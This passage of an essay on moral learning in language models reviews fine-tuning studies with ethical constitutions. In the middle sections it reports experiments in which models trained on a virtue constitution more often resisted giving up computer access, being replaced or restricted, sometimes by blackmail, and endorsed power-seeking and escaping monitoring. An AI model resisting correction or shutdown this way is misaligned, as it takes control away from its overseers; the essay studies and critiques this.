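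Statements in the constitution such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than procedures that began "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Dhoot and colleagues found that the choice of model and the amount of training had more influence than most of these details, so their results don't support a general ranking of descriptions above examples.

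### From a few cases to a whole ethical theory

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* whether good behaviour spreads in the same way, and whether a model trained on a few cases takes on the ethical theory behind them.

One experiment started with a version of Mistral-7B that had been trained only to be helpful and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. It used four constitutions, based on consequentialism, Kant's ethics of duty, Aristotle's virtues, and the idea that AI systems should be subordinate to people. Another model criticised unsafe answers and rewrote them to fit each constitution. One set of models was trained on 500 rewritten answers about many kinds of harm, while others were trained on 500 answers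 about harassment alone or illegal acts alone.

Narrow training also made models safer on other harms. In a test that covered many of these, even the worst of the narrowly trained models gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The choice of theory also mattered. Among models trained on all kinds of harm, the one given Aristotle's virtues was the safest, but among those trained only on harassment, the consequentialist model was safest.

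The researchers then asked the models whether they endorsed each of 360 statements typical of the different theories. The consequentialist models became more utilitarian and less inclined to accept fixed moral rules, and the Kantian models moved the other way. A model trained only to refuse to help with harassment could therefore pick up something of the theory that shaped its refusals. The results for virtue were less informative because the original model already agreed with most of the virtue statements, and the results for subordination were unclear because the models hedged so much.

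This is an impressive training result, but it supports neither theory. Like Smith's two philosophers, copies of one model moved towards rival theories, in this case because their training data differed. If broad and coherent change were a sign of truth, it would be evidence for both theories.

### Would a virtuous model be dangerous?

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, the same research group (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) argues that successfully giving a model a virtuous character could be a problem. They compared the constitution based on Aristotle's virtues with the subordinate one and with a generic constitution that told the model to be helpful and harmless.

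Some of their models, which they call "conversion" models, were already helpful and harmless from training on the generic constitution. They gave these models increasing amounts of further training on answers that fitted one of the other two constitutions. This imitates what might happen if a developer tried to make an ordinary assistant more virtuous or more obedient. As a control, they gave some models more of the generic training. The name "conversion" doesn't imply that the models had an outlook to change.

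The main test of existential risk used 779 statements on topics such as acquiring power, escaping human monitoring, improving oneself and standing one's ground. The researchers counted how often a model endorsed the answer they thought would be dangerous in an extremely capable system. More training on virtue raised this number, more training on subordination lowered it, and more generic training had no significant effect. The order was reversed in a separate test of harmful requests, such as help with making weapons or spreading lies. The subordinate models were easier to misuse, which makes sense, since a system trained to defer to people will also defer to those who mean harm.

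The researchers repeated the comparison between virtuous and subordinate models with larger models, and tested their behaviour as well as what they endorsed. In some tests, the researchers used another model to pressure the tested model over several turns to give up access to computers or control of a process. In others, the tested model read in its inbox that the organisation planned to replace it or restrict its tools. The virtuous models resisted more often than the subordinate ones.

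Much of this may follow from how the researchers defined virtue. Their virtuous constitution emphasises autonomy, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence, and their list of dangerous attitudes includes wanting to improve oneself and to be free from monitoring, so training on the constitution is likely to increase those attitudes. Murdoch and Śāntideva thought goodness meant becoming less concerned with oneself, and a constitution based on their work might have given quite different results.

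Del Pinal and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that an agent with little interest in its own identity, excellence or right to demand justification would arguably be subordinate. But humility and obedience are different. A nurse who cares nothing for her own status may still refuse to falsify a patient's record. The instruction that worked best for Kutasov and colleagues also combined independence with restraint, since the model was supposed to object loudly to rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans.

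The measure of resistance is also broad. In the inbox tests, a system counted as acting against a decision whether it asked for the decision to be reconsidered or resorted to blackmail, a difference that would matter to an employer taking on a new assistant.

These replies weaken the title's claim, but a problem remains. If a system resists correction whenever it judges the correction unjustified, people depend on its judgement being good. Del Pinal and colleagues say that virtuous and very capable systems might let people flourish, but they worry that whether people flourish would no longer be entirely up to people.

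### Training on reasons without persuasion

Someone who hears an argument for honesty can reject a premise, ask for clarification or notice that the conclusion doesn't follow. Fine-tuning a model on text that contains an argument, by contrast, makes the model more likely to produce that text, whether the argument is good or bad. The model that cited American interests had learned to produce the reason given in its training data, which isn't evidence that it had weighed the reason and found it convincing.

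Researchers could test for something closer to persuasion by training two models on the same rules and decisions, giving one sound reasons and the other unsound reasons of similar length and style. If both improved equally, the quality of the reasoning would not explain the improvement. None of these experiments made that comparison, though the one with three constitutions came close.

A defender of the models might follow McDowell and say that children don't acquire their values by persuasion either, yet they can still gain moral knowledge. This is a fair point, because the cause of a belief need not be its justification, so training could in principle leave a model able to recognise good reasons. The model that learned from giving advice and then resisted temptation in unfamiliar scenarios is slight evidence of such an ability. But if the persona selection hypothesis is right, the advice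 may only have brought out a decent character that the model could already imitate.

The spread of behaviour from a few cases to many is also only partly like a change of outlook. A model trained on one kind of case can change its answers about many others, much as Koestler's conversion changed how he saw a famine. But these researchers counted refusals, endorsements and choices. They did not measure what a model notices or anything like feeling, and such counts would not have shown the change in M.

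A model's expressed values can also vary in ways that are hard to explain as insight. Anthropic found that Claude leaned towards caution and candour in English but towards deference and warmth in Arabic. Some of the difference may be appropriate politeness, or people may ask different things in the two languages. But if caution is the right response to a medical question, it should still be right when the question is translated.

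In all these experiments, people decided beforehand which answers were good. The researchers at Anthropic already knew blackmail was wrong and tested whether their model would avoid it. Someone might test whether a model could gain moral knowledge missing from its training data by training it only on writing from 1750 that accepted the slave trade and seeing whether it ever objected.
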